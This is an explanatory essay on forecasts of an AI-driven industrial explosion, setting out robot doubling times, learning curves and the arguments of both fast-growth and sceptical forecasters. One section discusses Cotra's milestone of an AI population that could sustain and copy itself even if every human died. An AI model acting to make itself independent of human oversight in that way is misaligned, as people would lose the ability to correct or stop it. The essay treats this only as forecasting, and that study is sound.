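# How fast advanced AI could scale up robotics and industry, and the role of manufacturing capacity

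## The question and how growth in robots is measured

An industrial explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing growth in physical production, in which robots and factories build more robots and factories. Some forecasters expect one once artificial intelligence (AI) can do the work that people now do. They reason that the supply of workers has limited production in every economy so far, because workers can't be manufactured as machines can. Machines that could do workers' jobs would remove that limit, because factories could make more of them.

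Forecasters disagree about how fast advanced AI could scale up robotics and industry, and much of the disagreement is about how far the need to build physical things would slow growth. A company with a capable AI program can start a second copy at once on any computer with room for it. A second robot needs its own frame, motors, gearboxes, battery and sensors, all manufactured from mined materials. A very clever AI might design a better motor in an afternoon, but someone would still have to build and equip a factory before production could start.

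### Four events that people run together

"When will the robots come?" can refer to any of four events: (1) AI becomes able to control robots well, (2) factories make robots in large numbers, (3) robots make most new robots, or (4) the whole physical economy, including steel, power plants and buildings, doubles in size. Years could pass between one event and the next, so a forecast for one is a poor guide to the others.

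A type of robot can be controlled well long before it exists in large numbers. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated this gap in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, where Lee used the driverless-taxi firm Waymo as one example. Waymo's cars already drive themselves, but Lee expects the firm to need years more before most taxis are driverless, because building factories and getting regulators' approval take time.

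People can build robots in large numbers without robot labour. They already run plants that make about 90 million cars a year, and they could make humanoids (roughly human-shaped robots that could in principle use workplaces and tools made for people) in much the same way. Having robots make most of the next robots is a far more demanding condition, because it also covers the work of the mines, smelters, chip plants and repair crews behind the assembly line. Lee worries about the last small share of each job. If robots do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile but the remaining 1% needs a person, that person has to be at the mine.

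The whole economy may take longer still to double, because the automated sector starts small. Suppose that robots and the factories that make them are a thousandth of the economy and double every year, while the rest of the economy doesn't grow. After five years this sector has grown 32-fold, but the whole economy is only about 3% larger. It takes ten years to double. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects much faster growth than this but a similar pattern, with the automated sector growing quickly from a low base and overall production taking several years to double.

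### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do the cognitive work people do, at a competitive cost. Binder compares using one to handing a task to a skilled employee or contractor. An AGI could design a gearbox and order the steel for it, but cutting the steel takes a machine. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, though it need not have deeper insight than a person can have. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of an extremely able mind that thinks sixty times as fast as a person, and so does an hour's thinking every minute. That speed would not make physical processes, such as concrete setting, any faster.

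Capital here means the physical equipment and structures used in production, such as a stamping press, the building that houses it and the power plant that supplies it. The argument depends on robots being capital too. Doubling the size of a factory without adding workers raises output by much less than double, while doubling both the factory and the workforce roughly doubles output, which economists call constant returns to scale. Firms today can use their profits to expand factories but not to make more people. 80,000 Hours explains that firms able to build robot workers could expand their factories and workforces together, and growth would compound at a much higher rate.

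Such growth can be described by its rate or its doubling time, and each can be calculated from the other. If a quantity grows at a continuous rate *g* per year, it multiplies by e^(*gt*) over *t* years. It has doubled when *gt* reaches 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, so the doubling time in years is 0.693 divided by the growth rate. Binder's technical series, *The AI industrial explosion*, uses a rate of 0.8 a year as an example, which gives a doubling time of about ten months. At that rate, compounding multiplies the quantity by 2.2 in a year, compared with 1.8 for what is usually meant by "80% a year". It also matters which quantity is doubling, because the number of robots at work, the number made each year and the economy's whole stock of capital can all grow at different speeds in the same year.

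A learning curve, also called Wright's law, is the regular fall in unit cost each time cumulative production (the total made to date) doubles. At a 20% fall per doubling, a robot that costs $100,000 would cost $80,000 after one doubling and $64,000 after two. Solar panels have followed roughly this curve, and a footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies it to humanoids over 16.6 doublings, for a total fall of about 97.5%. That would bring the $100,000 robot down to roughly $2,500. Over so many doublings, a small difference in the rate greatly changes the result. The paper also reports that solar prices fell more than 200-fold while installed capacity rose more than 100,000-fold, which is nearer 27% per doubling and would bring the robot down to about $500. The curve relates cost to the amount produced, so predicting when costs will fall also requires an estimate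 of how fast production will grow.

Payback time is how long a machine takes to produce as much value, or energy, as it took to build. Binder gives the example of a $30,000 robot that replaces a worker paid $30 an hour. Working around the clock, it does $720 worth of work a day and pays for itself in six weeks. This assumes that the robot matches a person at every hour of the day, and that it sells at a price Binder expects only at the production volumes of the car industry. Even if both assumptions hold, a buyer may have to wait for a factory with room for the order. Payback time therefore measures how eagerly people would invest, and is not by itself a doubling time for robots.

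### Sixteen doublings

Cotra puts current production of humanoid robots at thousands to tens of thousands a year. Starting from 16,000 a year, reaching one billion a year would take about sixteen doublings, because one billion is 62,500 times 16,000 and sixteen doublings multiply a number by 65,536. This would take 16 years if annual production doubled every year, 8 years if it doubled every six months, and 4 years if it doubled every three months.

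The same sum from a higher starting point comes out very differently:

| Starting output (robots a year) | Doublings to one billion | Doubling every year | Doubling every six months | Doubling every three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 16 | 16 years | 8 years | 4 years |
| 1 million | 10 | 10 years | 5 years | 2.5 years |
| 100 million | 3.3 | 3.3 years | 1.7 years | 10 months |

There is some reason to take the last row seriously. American car factories switched to making military aircraft soon after the Second World War broke out, and 80,000 Hours thinks it possible that today's car factories, if converted, could make between 100 million and one billion human-sized robots a year. Even the low end of that range is more than twelve doublings above 16,000 a year. To go from 16,000 to a billion as soon as in the last row through faster growth alone, annual production would have to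 double about every two and a half months. The starting base, and how well builders can use existing factories, therefore matter as much as the pace of growth afterwards.

How much that shortcut would help depends on what a car factory can make. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a rough comparison by size. One billion robots is about ten times the number of cars made in a year, but a car is about ten times as big and heavy as a robot, so the total tonnage is similar. This is weak evidence that robots would be similarly difficult to make, because a robot hand full of small motors and sensors is much harder to make than a door panel of the same weight. Converting the factories would also use up part of the time saved.

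The table also assumes that each doubling time stays constant, which is optimistic. Going from 16,000 robots a year to 32,000 might take some extra floor space and larger orders to suppliers who mostly serve other customers. The final doubling adds 500 million robots a year, and no supplier has parts on that scale to spare. Forecasters therefore have to justify assuming a constant doubling time through all sixteen doublings.

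Cotra asked Lee whether it would be right to extend the trend if everyone agreed that the robots were good enough and production went from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000 in successive years. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth becomes quite predictable once it has begun, but would not extrapolate reliability in the same way. A robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor is not economically viable, however many the factory ships.

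Annual production also differs from the number of robots in existence. With steady growth from a small start, the total ever built is roughly annual production divided by the growth rate, so faster growth means fewer robots exist when production reaches a given level. When production reached one billion a year, there would be about 1.4 billion robots if it had doubled every year, but only about 360 million if it had doubled every three months.

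### Where the idea comes from

The idea of industry that copies itself is much older than the present debate. In lectures in 1948 and 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann described a thought experiment in which a machine follows instructions on a tape, takes parts from a stockroom, assembles a copy of itself and then copies the tape into it. Arthur Burks completed the work after von Neumann's death and published it as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle note in their survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that von Neumann postponed the problems of force and energy and that nobody ever built the machine. He also assumed that the stockroom was already full, and much of today's argument is about the supply of parts.

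Von Neumann's earlier paper *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, which he read at Princeton in 1932 and which came out in English in 1945, describes an economy that makes its goods from one another and reinvests everything beyond the workers' necessities. He assumed that labour could expand without limit, which is untrue of people but which capable robots would make true. When such an economy grows in fixed proportions, it can grow only as fast as its slowest-growing good. If a year's production yields 1.8 times the motors that went into it but only 1.2 times the chips, the whole economy can grow no more than 1.2-fold until its managers shift resources from motors to chips. The best mix gives the maximum growth rate, or Von Neumann growth rate, which is the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if all output is reinvested.

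The researcher Carl Shulman applied this kind of reasoning to AI in two long interviews. In the first, with Dwarkesh Patel in 2023, he discussed how quickly robots from existing factories could come to dominate the economy. In the second, Wiblin and Harris's *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (2024), he argued that growth would come to depend on how fast the machine economy can copy all its components, rather than on the number of people. The best-known image of the idea comes from *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a 2024 essay in the series *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher: "self-replicating robot factories quickly covering all of the Nevada desert". The essay reproduces the economist Robin Hanson's estimates of how long the world economy took to double in each era, from 860 years under farming to 15 under modern industry,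 with question marks for superintelligence. Aschenbrenner accepted that robotics might delay this growth, but only by a few years. Shulman and Aschenbrenner raised the question, and later work, such as Davidson and Hadshar's in 2025, has tried to answer it with numerical estimates.

One view is that AI able to do people's work would soon have capable robot bodies, and that robots and factories would then multiply far faster than any past industry has grown. Another is that greater intelligence could speed up this growth only so far, because people and machines would still have to build the factories, parts, supply chains and practical know-how in the physical world.

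## The case for rapid industrialisation

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought estimate how fast robots could multiply. They expect this growth to begin later than the growth in AI. The number of robots would at first double roughly once a year, and eventually it might double in weeks or days. They call their work a rough research note and acknowledge that any estimate of the speed requires many assumptions. But their arithmetic is simple enough to check step by step, and other forecasters who expect rapid growth make similar calculations.

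### Why robots would multiply later than AI

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to take over office work and research before manual work. AI research covers a fairly narrow range of tasks, all done on computers, and researchers leave documents and meeting notes that an AI can learn from. Data on how a plumber fits a pipe are scarcer and cost more to collect, because someone has to do the job with real pipes while sensors record it. For a time, AI might do most AI research while people still did most physical work.

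Davidson and Hadshar also expect industry, once it begins to grow, to grow more slowly than AI. The computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less. They guess that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years. That range overlaps with the figures for AI, so it is fairly weak evidence that industry will grow more slowly. A better reason is that nobody can copy a robot as quickly as an AI program. Even with a perfect humanoid design, a company would need years to make its first few million robots.

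### People working under AI direction

Before robots are good enough to do manual work, AI could direct the people who do it. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones, so an AI could watch each job and advise them as they work. The AI could also use the recordings to improve how a whole factory runs, or to coordinate many crews on one large project. Davidson and Hadshar put this first because it doesn't require better robots.

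Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI that directs human workers could raise physical output about tenfold. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, so good advice from AI might double what each person produces. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, so better management might add a factor of three. Office workers who had lost their jobs to AI might also move into manual work, doubling the number of manual workers. Multiplying 2 by 3 by 2 gives 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round down to 10. An economy growing at 3% a year takes about 77 years to grow tenfold.

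The multiplication seems to overstate the gain, because extra workers need extra machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts labour's share of income in British production and construction at around 50%. In the formula economists usually use, a 50% share means that output rises with the square root of labour if the stock of machines stays the same, so doubling the workforce would raise output by only 41%. The same limit would apply to making each worker twice as productive, and correcting for both brings the total gain down from 12 to 6. Part of the best firms' lead presumably also comes from newer equipment, which advice can't supply.

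Even a sixfold gain would be enormous, but it would happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. Davidson and Hadshar say that how fast the gain came would depend on regulation and on how readily people adapted. The gain matters for what follows mainly because these workers would build the first robot factories.

### Robot factories that build robot factories

In the second stage, robots gradually take over physical tasks until they can do all of them, including making more robots. Davidson and Hadshar have in mind a whole set of factories that can together reproduce the set, rather than a single robot that builds a copy of itself. Each factory would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines. Many early robots might be humanoids, but later it would be more efficient to redesign the factories' equipment and use more specialised robots.

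The number of robots in the world most recently doubled in six years. Davidson and Hadshar used two methods to estimate how quickly it could double with today's physical technology but plenty of cheap AI.

The first compares the value of factories with what they produce. A factory worth $1 billion that makes $1 billion worth of new equipment a year can produce the equivalent of a second factory in a year. Davidson and Hadshar put American manufacturing's physical capital in 2022 at $5.4 trillion and its value added at $2.6 trillion. Value added is the value of output minus the materials and services that firms bought to make it. (Their text mistakenly has "bn" for both figures.) Dividing physical capital by value added gives about two years.

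Davidson and Hadshar then adjust this figure in both directions. A complex factory often takes more than a year to build. Value added also includes wages, roughly half of production costs, which firms can't spend on new machines while they still have workers to pay. But automated factories could run all night, and they think this would more than make up for the labour costs. They also suggest very capable AI managers might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate is about a year or less.

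The calculation's $5.4 trillion leaves out a good deal of capital. Manufacturers buy ore, electricity and transport from other industries, so doubling the factories would eventually require twice as many mines and power plants too. Binder accounts for this capital with input-output tables, the official statistics on what each industry buys from every other industry.

The second method starts with an imaginary robot that can do any manual job. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume that the robot works three times as many hours and does twice as much per hour, so its work is worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. Binder's payback time of six weeks came from similar reasoning about a $30,000 robot, so the result depends heavily on the robot's price.

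Davidson and Hadshar think five months is too short for a doubling time, because the price of a robot covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. A manufacturer might spread that cost over ten years of production. To double the number of robots in one year, someone has to pay for a new set of factories in that year, so the factory cost per robot is ten times as high. For a doubling in two years, it is five times as high. A robot earns $480,000 in two years, or 4.8 times its price (Davidson and Hadshar say six times, which doesn't fit their other figures). The factory accounts for only part of the robot's price, but even if it accounted for all of it, those earnings would nearly cover the higher cost.

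Construction speed is another obstacle. A new factory now takes one to two years to build, and a five-month doubling would leave only weeks for construction. With both corrections, the estimated doubling time rises to between one and two years. Davidson and Hadshar then halve it, supposing that half the cost of a robot pays for human thinking that AI could do cheaply. The result is again about a year or less, though they put less weight on this method than on the first.

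The agreement between the two results is less impressive than it seems. Without the savings from AI, one method gives a doubling time of about two years and the other gives one to two years. Both fall to a year or less because Davidson and Hadshar assume, without direct measurements, that AI would make production at least twice as efficient. In the main text they say that the first doubling times might be "on the order of a year", but the appendix ends with "a few years".

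The longer figure fits the historical record better. Davidson and Hadshar point out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years when demand was high. Each of those industries could draw on a much larger economy for materials, machines and workers. Robot makers could do the same at first, but not once their sector had grown to the size of the economy.

### How growth could accelerate

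If robot technology stayed the same, the number of robots would keep doubling at a steady pace. If robots cost half as much to make, the same factories could make twice as many, and the growth rate would double. How quickly growth speeds up therefore depends on how much production it takes to halve the cost.

Davidson and Hadshar say they have no trustworthy data on how many times robot production must double for costs to halve. The only figure they found is one doubling, from the investment firm ARK Invest, which didn't publish its raw data. The figure is about three for the economy as a whole and ranges from one to ten in the chemical industry. It is also about three for solar panels, whose cost falls 20% with each doubling of production. Computer chips needed only 0.2 doublings, but Davidson and Hadshar treat them as an outlier. They conclude that the robot stock would probably double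 between one and five times before its growth rate doubled.

The difference between one and five is very large over a long period of growth. The table assumes that the stock takes one year to double at first and that the growth rate then rises in steps. The last column shows how long sixteen doublings would take, which is enough to raise annual production from 16,000 robots to a billion if production grew as fast as the stock.

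| Doublings of the stock before its growth rate doubles | Time until the stock doubles every six and a half weeks | Growth in the stock by then | Time for sixteen doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 years | 8-fold | 2 years |
| 3 | 5.3 years | 512-fold | 5.8 years |
| 5 | 8.8 years | about 33,000-fold | 8.9 years |

Without any acceleration, sixteen doublings would take 16 years. The top row can't be literally right, since the last of its sixteen doublings would take about 15 minutes. But if no doubling could take less than a week, the total would rise by only about two months, because the first few doublings take most of the time.

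The results in the table all depend on everything else getting cheaper along with robots. Davidson and Hadshar call this a big uncertainty. If factories, machines or infrastructure had a slower learning curve and nobody found a substitute, the slowest could hold back the rest, as the slowest-growing good does in von Neumann's model.

### How fast growth could become

Eventually factories would be unable to make large objects any faster. Davidson and Hadshar think engineers would then turn to smaller machines, and finally to nanotechnology, very small machines that could build a wide range of structures. Smaller things have more surface area relative to their volume, so they can take in material faster for each gram they weigh. This is one reason bacteria reproduce faster than larger organisms.

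To estimate how fast self-replicating machines might multiply, Davidson and Hadshar looked at living things. Some bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple a model for machines that have to rebuild an entire economy, so Davidson and Hadshar considered animals with brains. Fruit fly populations can double in days in ideal conditions, and rats, their more cautious example, in about six weeks. They take a doubling time of days or weeks as the upper limit on speed.

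They also checked whether growth would first reach a limit on how many robots the Earth can support. If robots used 5% of the sunlight that reaches the planet, and each needed 100 watts, as a human body does, there could be 100 trillion of them. That is a billion times the number of humanoids that companies had made by 2025. Extending the learning curves that far gives a doubling time of a few days on cautious assumptions, a few hours on middling ones and less than a second on the most aggressive. The last result is impossible, which is a good reason not to put much trust in the others. The learning curve for solar panels covers growth of about 100,000-fold, and this calculation extends similar curves over 10,000 times as much growth.

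The comparison with animals has a further weakness. Flies and rats eat food that plants and other animals have already made, so they start with something like von Neumann's full stockroom. A robot economy would have to refine its own metals and make its own chips.

### Faster and slower versions

Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects a much quicker start. He has guessed that factories would be making a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. He reasoned that even without superintelligence, if people wanted humanoids as badly as they wanted aircraft in the Second World War, production might grow tenfold a year, from 10,000 robots a year to a billion in five years. He thought superintelligence could do the same in about one year if it ran the whole effort. However, even the five-year scenario is faster than the wartime precedent.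 By his own reading of the figures, aircraft production grew tenfold only in the first year or two and then roughly doubled each year.

To go from making 16,000 robots a year to a billion a year within one year, at a steady growth rate, production would have to double about every three weeks. Kokotajlo expects a superintelligence to start with existing industry instead. In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he said that its owners would probably buy or partner with car factories and convert them. The factories would make mining robots, construction robots and machine tools as well as humanoids. The owners would also pay millions of people to work in special economic zones. Many would know nothing about construction, and a superintelligence would watch through their phones and tell them where to put each part. This is the same idea as Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, except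 that Kokotajlo expects it to happen at the speed of a war effort.

Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that superintelligence would learn to control robots incredibly fast, and that making enough robots would be more of a bottleneck. He suggested that a robot economy could in principle eventually double every few weeks, because grass does, and possibly every few hours, because algae do. Grass is a better comparison than flies, since it needs little more than sunlight and water. But a robot economy would have to produce far more kinds of things than grass does, from ball bearings to power stations.

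In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect a gradual start, because people would have to help build the first capable robots. They think output could then double every few years or even every few months. For the slower estimate, they note that new power plants and high-tech factories take one to three years to build, although Tesla finished its Shanghai car factory in ten months. They assume that automated factories could build their own equivalent in two years if they did nothing else, and that they would spend three-quarters of their effort on this. The number of factories would then grow by 75% every two years, doubling about every two and a half years.

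The faster figure is based on a robot that does $250,000 worth of work a year, costs $100,000 to buy and $25,000 a year to run, and so pays for itself in less than six months. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that the number of robots could grow faster than their earnings alone could fund, because such high returns would attract outside investors. If they are right, construction time would limit growth more than money would.

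They also explain why growth might keep accelerating. If the industry that makes robots and AI chips doubled, and the larger population of AIs then found any way to improve efficiency, output would more than double. AI that improves only its own software eventually runs short of chips, but AI that also expands the industry producing them could keep improving until natural resources became scarce. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill likewise argue that the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software.

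MacAskill and Moorhouse think scarcity is a long way off. Solar panels on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts could supply a hundred times as much energy as the world uses now. With today's designs, those panels would need about 20 billion tons of copper, but known and estimated deposits total only about 6.6 billion, enough for roughly five doublings of energy supply. They expect better mining, or designs that need less copper, to make up the difference.

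Cotra's forecast, published in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence at the start of 2026, is for a different milestone, a self-sufficient population of AIs. By this she means AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and chips, repair the buildings and power supply, and find new materials when the old ones ran out. She thinks such a population might exist within five years, and more likely than not within ten.

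Cotra's milestone is harder to reach than Kokotajlo's because a single irreplaceable human job would rule out self-sufficiency, while a billion robots could depend on a few thousand human specialists and still count towards his forecast. But it is easier in another way, because her definition sets no minimum speed and machines that took thirty years to double would qualify. Her definition also requires people to have put AI to work throughout the supply chain. If AI could run power plants but people still ran them, the milestone might not have arrived.

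Cotra doesn't expect that last condition to cause much delay. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would hold back adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities, because the companies involved already automate whatever they can. In her debate with Lee, she added that her forecast assumes companies will automate physical work and software at the same time. She also thinks the first self-sufficient AI might not depend on ordinary robots, because superintelligent systems might direct laboratory research that led to tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. She guesses that keeping today's AI running takes tens of millions of people, and would like researchers to track how that number changes.

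### When forecasters expect the AI to arrive

All these forecasts depend on when sufficiently capable AI arrives, and in November 2026 some prominent forecasters moved that date much earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to superintelligence, will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development substantially.

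Their main evidence was a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance by November.

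The AI Futures Project had already shortened its forecasts earlier in the year. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only a slight change. Because the forecasts moved this much within a year, they could easily move again, in either direction.

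Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, draws a weaker conclusion from the METR report, noting that it covers only AI research. An AI could be superb at that and still lack data from other fields, so the step from there to superintelligence might be slow. This matters especially for robots, because data on physical work are among the hardest to collect. Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration.

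Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects full automation of AI research sooner than before, but is less confident than the AI Futures Project that progress will then keep accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half. Unless there is a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030.

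If superintelligence arrived at the end of 2027, Kokotajlo's guess would mean a billion robots a year by about the end of 2028. If it arrived at the end of 2030, the date would be three years later. Uncertainty about the first doubling time can move the date by more than three years. In the middle row of the table, sixteen doublings take nearly six years if the first takes one year, and nearly twelve if it takes two. The doublings would begin only once robots could do all the physical work of making more robots, which might be some time after superintelligence arrived.

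## The case that capacity must be built first

Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, asked them how soon AI could keep itself running and growing without people. Cotra thought this was more likely than not within ten years. Lee put the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

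Lee also expects that, once someone has built a humanoid prototype with all the abilities of a person, it will take another 10 to 20 years before the world has 100 million or a billion robots that are cost-effective and easy to repair. This is far slower than Kokotajlo's guess, but it still implies fast growth. Starting from a first batch of 1,000, the number of robots would have to double every 6 to 14 months. Davidson and Hadshar's first doubling time is also about a year.

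Slow multiplication therefore explains only part of Lee's 50-year forecast. If the robots need at most 20 years to multiply, at least 30 years must be spent on other things, presumably in large part on developing a robot good enough to copy.

People who expect slow growth make three separate claims: that robots won't be good enough soon, that good robots would take a long time to multiply, and that people and governments won't let them multiply fast. Evidence for one claim can be weak evidence for the others.

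### Robots worth copying

Lee accepts that robots can already walk, see and pick things up. He doubts that they can do useful work cheaply for years, and thinks their hands lack the touch and dexterity of human hands. He imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repair after a few days, whereas a human body can work for 10 to 30 years.

Repairs could easily cancel out the savings from a robot. The $30,000 robot in Binder's example does about $5,000 worth of work a week. If it broke down every week and each repair cost $5,000, it would never pay for itself.

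Lee also thinks it is hard to predict when engineers will make robots reliable enough. Ten years ago, he says, Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly. Reaching 99.99% meant making one-hundredth as many mistakes, and nobody could tell from the earlier progress how long that would take.

Lee bases his 10% or 20% chance of "never" on a comparison with birds. Aircraft outdo birds in some respects, but nobody knows how to build a machine that lands on a branch and uses as little energy as a bird. Human hands may have a similar advantage over steel and plastic, since a cut finger heals. Lee thinks sufficiently clever AI would probably find a solution, but the solution might require a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop.

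Cotra mainly replies that today's humanoids lack intelligence more than good bodies. If she is right, better AI could make existing designs useful very quickly, and much of Lee's 30 years would be unnecessary. Lee concedes that robots needn't match people in everything. He thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, though people might have to redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs.

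### People for the last 1%

Even a good humanoid robot has to compete with simpler machines. Lee says that for most factory tasks, a cheaper and more durable robot can already do 90% of the work if a person sets a box of parts beside it. He expects firms to keep using such robots, automating 95% to 99% of each job and hiring people for the rest. Output could grow greatly but would still depend on human workers.

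Those people would also have to be in the right places. Besides the mine in Chile, Lee mentions loggers, workers who climb telephone poles to replace cables, and workers who pull fibre through crawl spaces. He thinks AI could direct such people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. When Cotra asked whether a few thousand people might then be enough, Lee guessed tens of millions, though he was unsure of the number.

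Binder has a good reply on growth. If people still have to do one task in 20, the workers robots replace can move into the remaining tasks, and production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of workers. He expects engineers to have automated those last tasks by then.

Lee's point about location weakens this reply. Suppose a quarry with five workers automates 99% of their work. If the remaining 1% can come up at any moment, the quarry still needs one person on site, so output per worker rises fivefold rather than a hundredfold. A travelling crew could raise output per worker further, but only if the work can wait. Still, a fivefold rise across the whole economy would be more than two doublings. AI would not be self-sufficient while it needed human helpers, but that need would not prevent the early stages of an industrial explosion.

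Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over most of the remaining tasks at around the same time. She compares this with language models, which learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time because developers trained them on a very broad range of material. It is uncertain whether robots will learn physical skills in the same way, because nobody has a comparable collection of recordings of people working in crawl spaces.

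### Starship's delivery robots

Lee's first example of slow growth is Starship Technologies, whose wheeled sidewalk robots deliver lunch at four miles an hour. After seeing them at George Mason University in 2020, he thought they would soon be everywhere. Six years later they aren't, although he thinks the hardware needed no major breakthrough. He isn't sure exactly why they spread so slowly, but he suspects that engineers had to make them more reliable and easier to repair, that people had to maintain them, and that profits were thin.

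Full Stack Economics' *I ordered robot takeout on two campuses with wildly different results* describes a Starship robot that delivered a doughnut at George Mason without any help. It also describes a woman who carried another company's robot across a street on her scooter, with the reporter's muffin inside the robot.

Lee's original Ars Technica article, *The pandemic is bringing us closer to our robot takeout future*, was more cautious than he now remembers. He wrote that human food delivery could seem outdated "in a decade or two", and only six years have passed.

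Starship has also grown faster than the example suggests. George Mason University's *Robot Love* (2023) describes the 25 robots that began work there in January 2019 as the world's largest fleet of delivery robots. Starship Technologies' *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026) reports that the company had more than 3,000 by April 2026. That would be about seven doublings in seven years, but Starship probably had robots elsewhere in 2019, so its whole fleet probably grew more slowly. Starship's published running totals imply about 1.3 million deliveries in 2024 and 2.5 million in 2025. The robots are still rare partly because Starship started with so few.

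The company's thin profits also make it a poor guide to how fast firms would build more valuable robots. Starship Technologies (2026) says its robots save $3 to $4 per grocery delivery compared with a courier. If 2,000 to 3,000 robots made the 2025 deliveries, each made about three deliveries and saved roughly $10 a day. The robot in Binder's example would earn about 70 times as much. Investors would have far more reason to fund factories for that robot, but only if it could replace a full-time worker, which Lee doubts will happen soon.

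In June 2026 Starship announced that it would leave American campuses and move more than 1,200 robots to grocery delivery, which it expects to grow tenfold in two years, or double about every seven months. This is the company's own target, so it deserves some scepticism, but Lee's example could look quite different by 2028.

### Waymo's slow expansion

Self-driving cars have taken much longer. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway near Munich. He first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. Brooks thinks people confuse the time it takes to make something work with the much longer time it takes to deploy it widely. He thinks even software usually takes 20 years or more to spread, and that hardware takes longer.

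The time it takes to build factories can't explain much of Waymo's slow expansion, though Lee blames it in part. A shortage of cars is clearly not the main problem, since Waymo had about 4,000 in October 2026 and the world's car plants make that many in less than half an hour. Waymo also has to fit its cars with sensors and computers, which may well limit it somewhat.

Caution and the difficulty of running the service explain more, and building more cars would fix neither. Brooks notes that Waymo stopped driving on freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents. He also describes three groups of people who support the cars: customer agents, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers who shut doors that passengers leave open. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found in California regulators' data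 that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger.

Waymo is therefore better evidence for two of the sceptics' claims, that reliability comes slowly and that society limits deployment, than for the claim that factories hold growth back. How far this applies to other robots depends on where they work. A driverless car can kill a stranger, so Waymo had to be very safe before it could expand. A robot in a fenced-off part of a factory is mainly a risk to goods, and the risk on construction sites and in mines is probably somewhere in between.

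Growth may also speed up now that the cars work. Waymo wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 and will spend part of a $5 billion loan on them (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Its fleet would have to double about every six months. Waymo will also need more remote operators (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). By September, it was open to the public in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Brooks doubts that any robotaxi service will reach 50 of the biggest American cities before 2028.

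### How fast organisations can change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more general reason to expect slow growth. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a better AI model changes the economy only after companies have built products with it, people have learned to use them, and organisations and laws have adjusted. Each step takes time, and even a more capable model doesn't remove the need for these steps. They expect the full effects to take decades.

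Their main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power did little for measured productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only after they had redesigned their buildings around production lines, changed how they trained and hired workers, and given those workers more freedom. They had to learn all this by experiment.

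Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against measuring adoption by counting users. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now old, and adoption has been much faster in some places. Binder reports that by August 2026, researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code.

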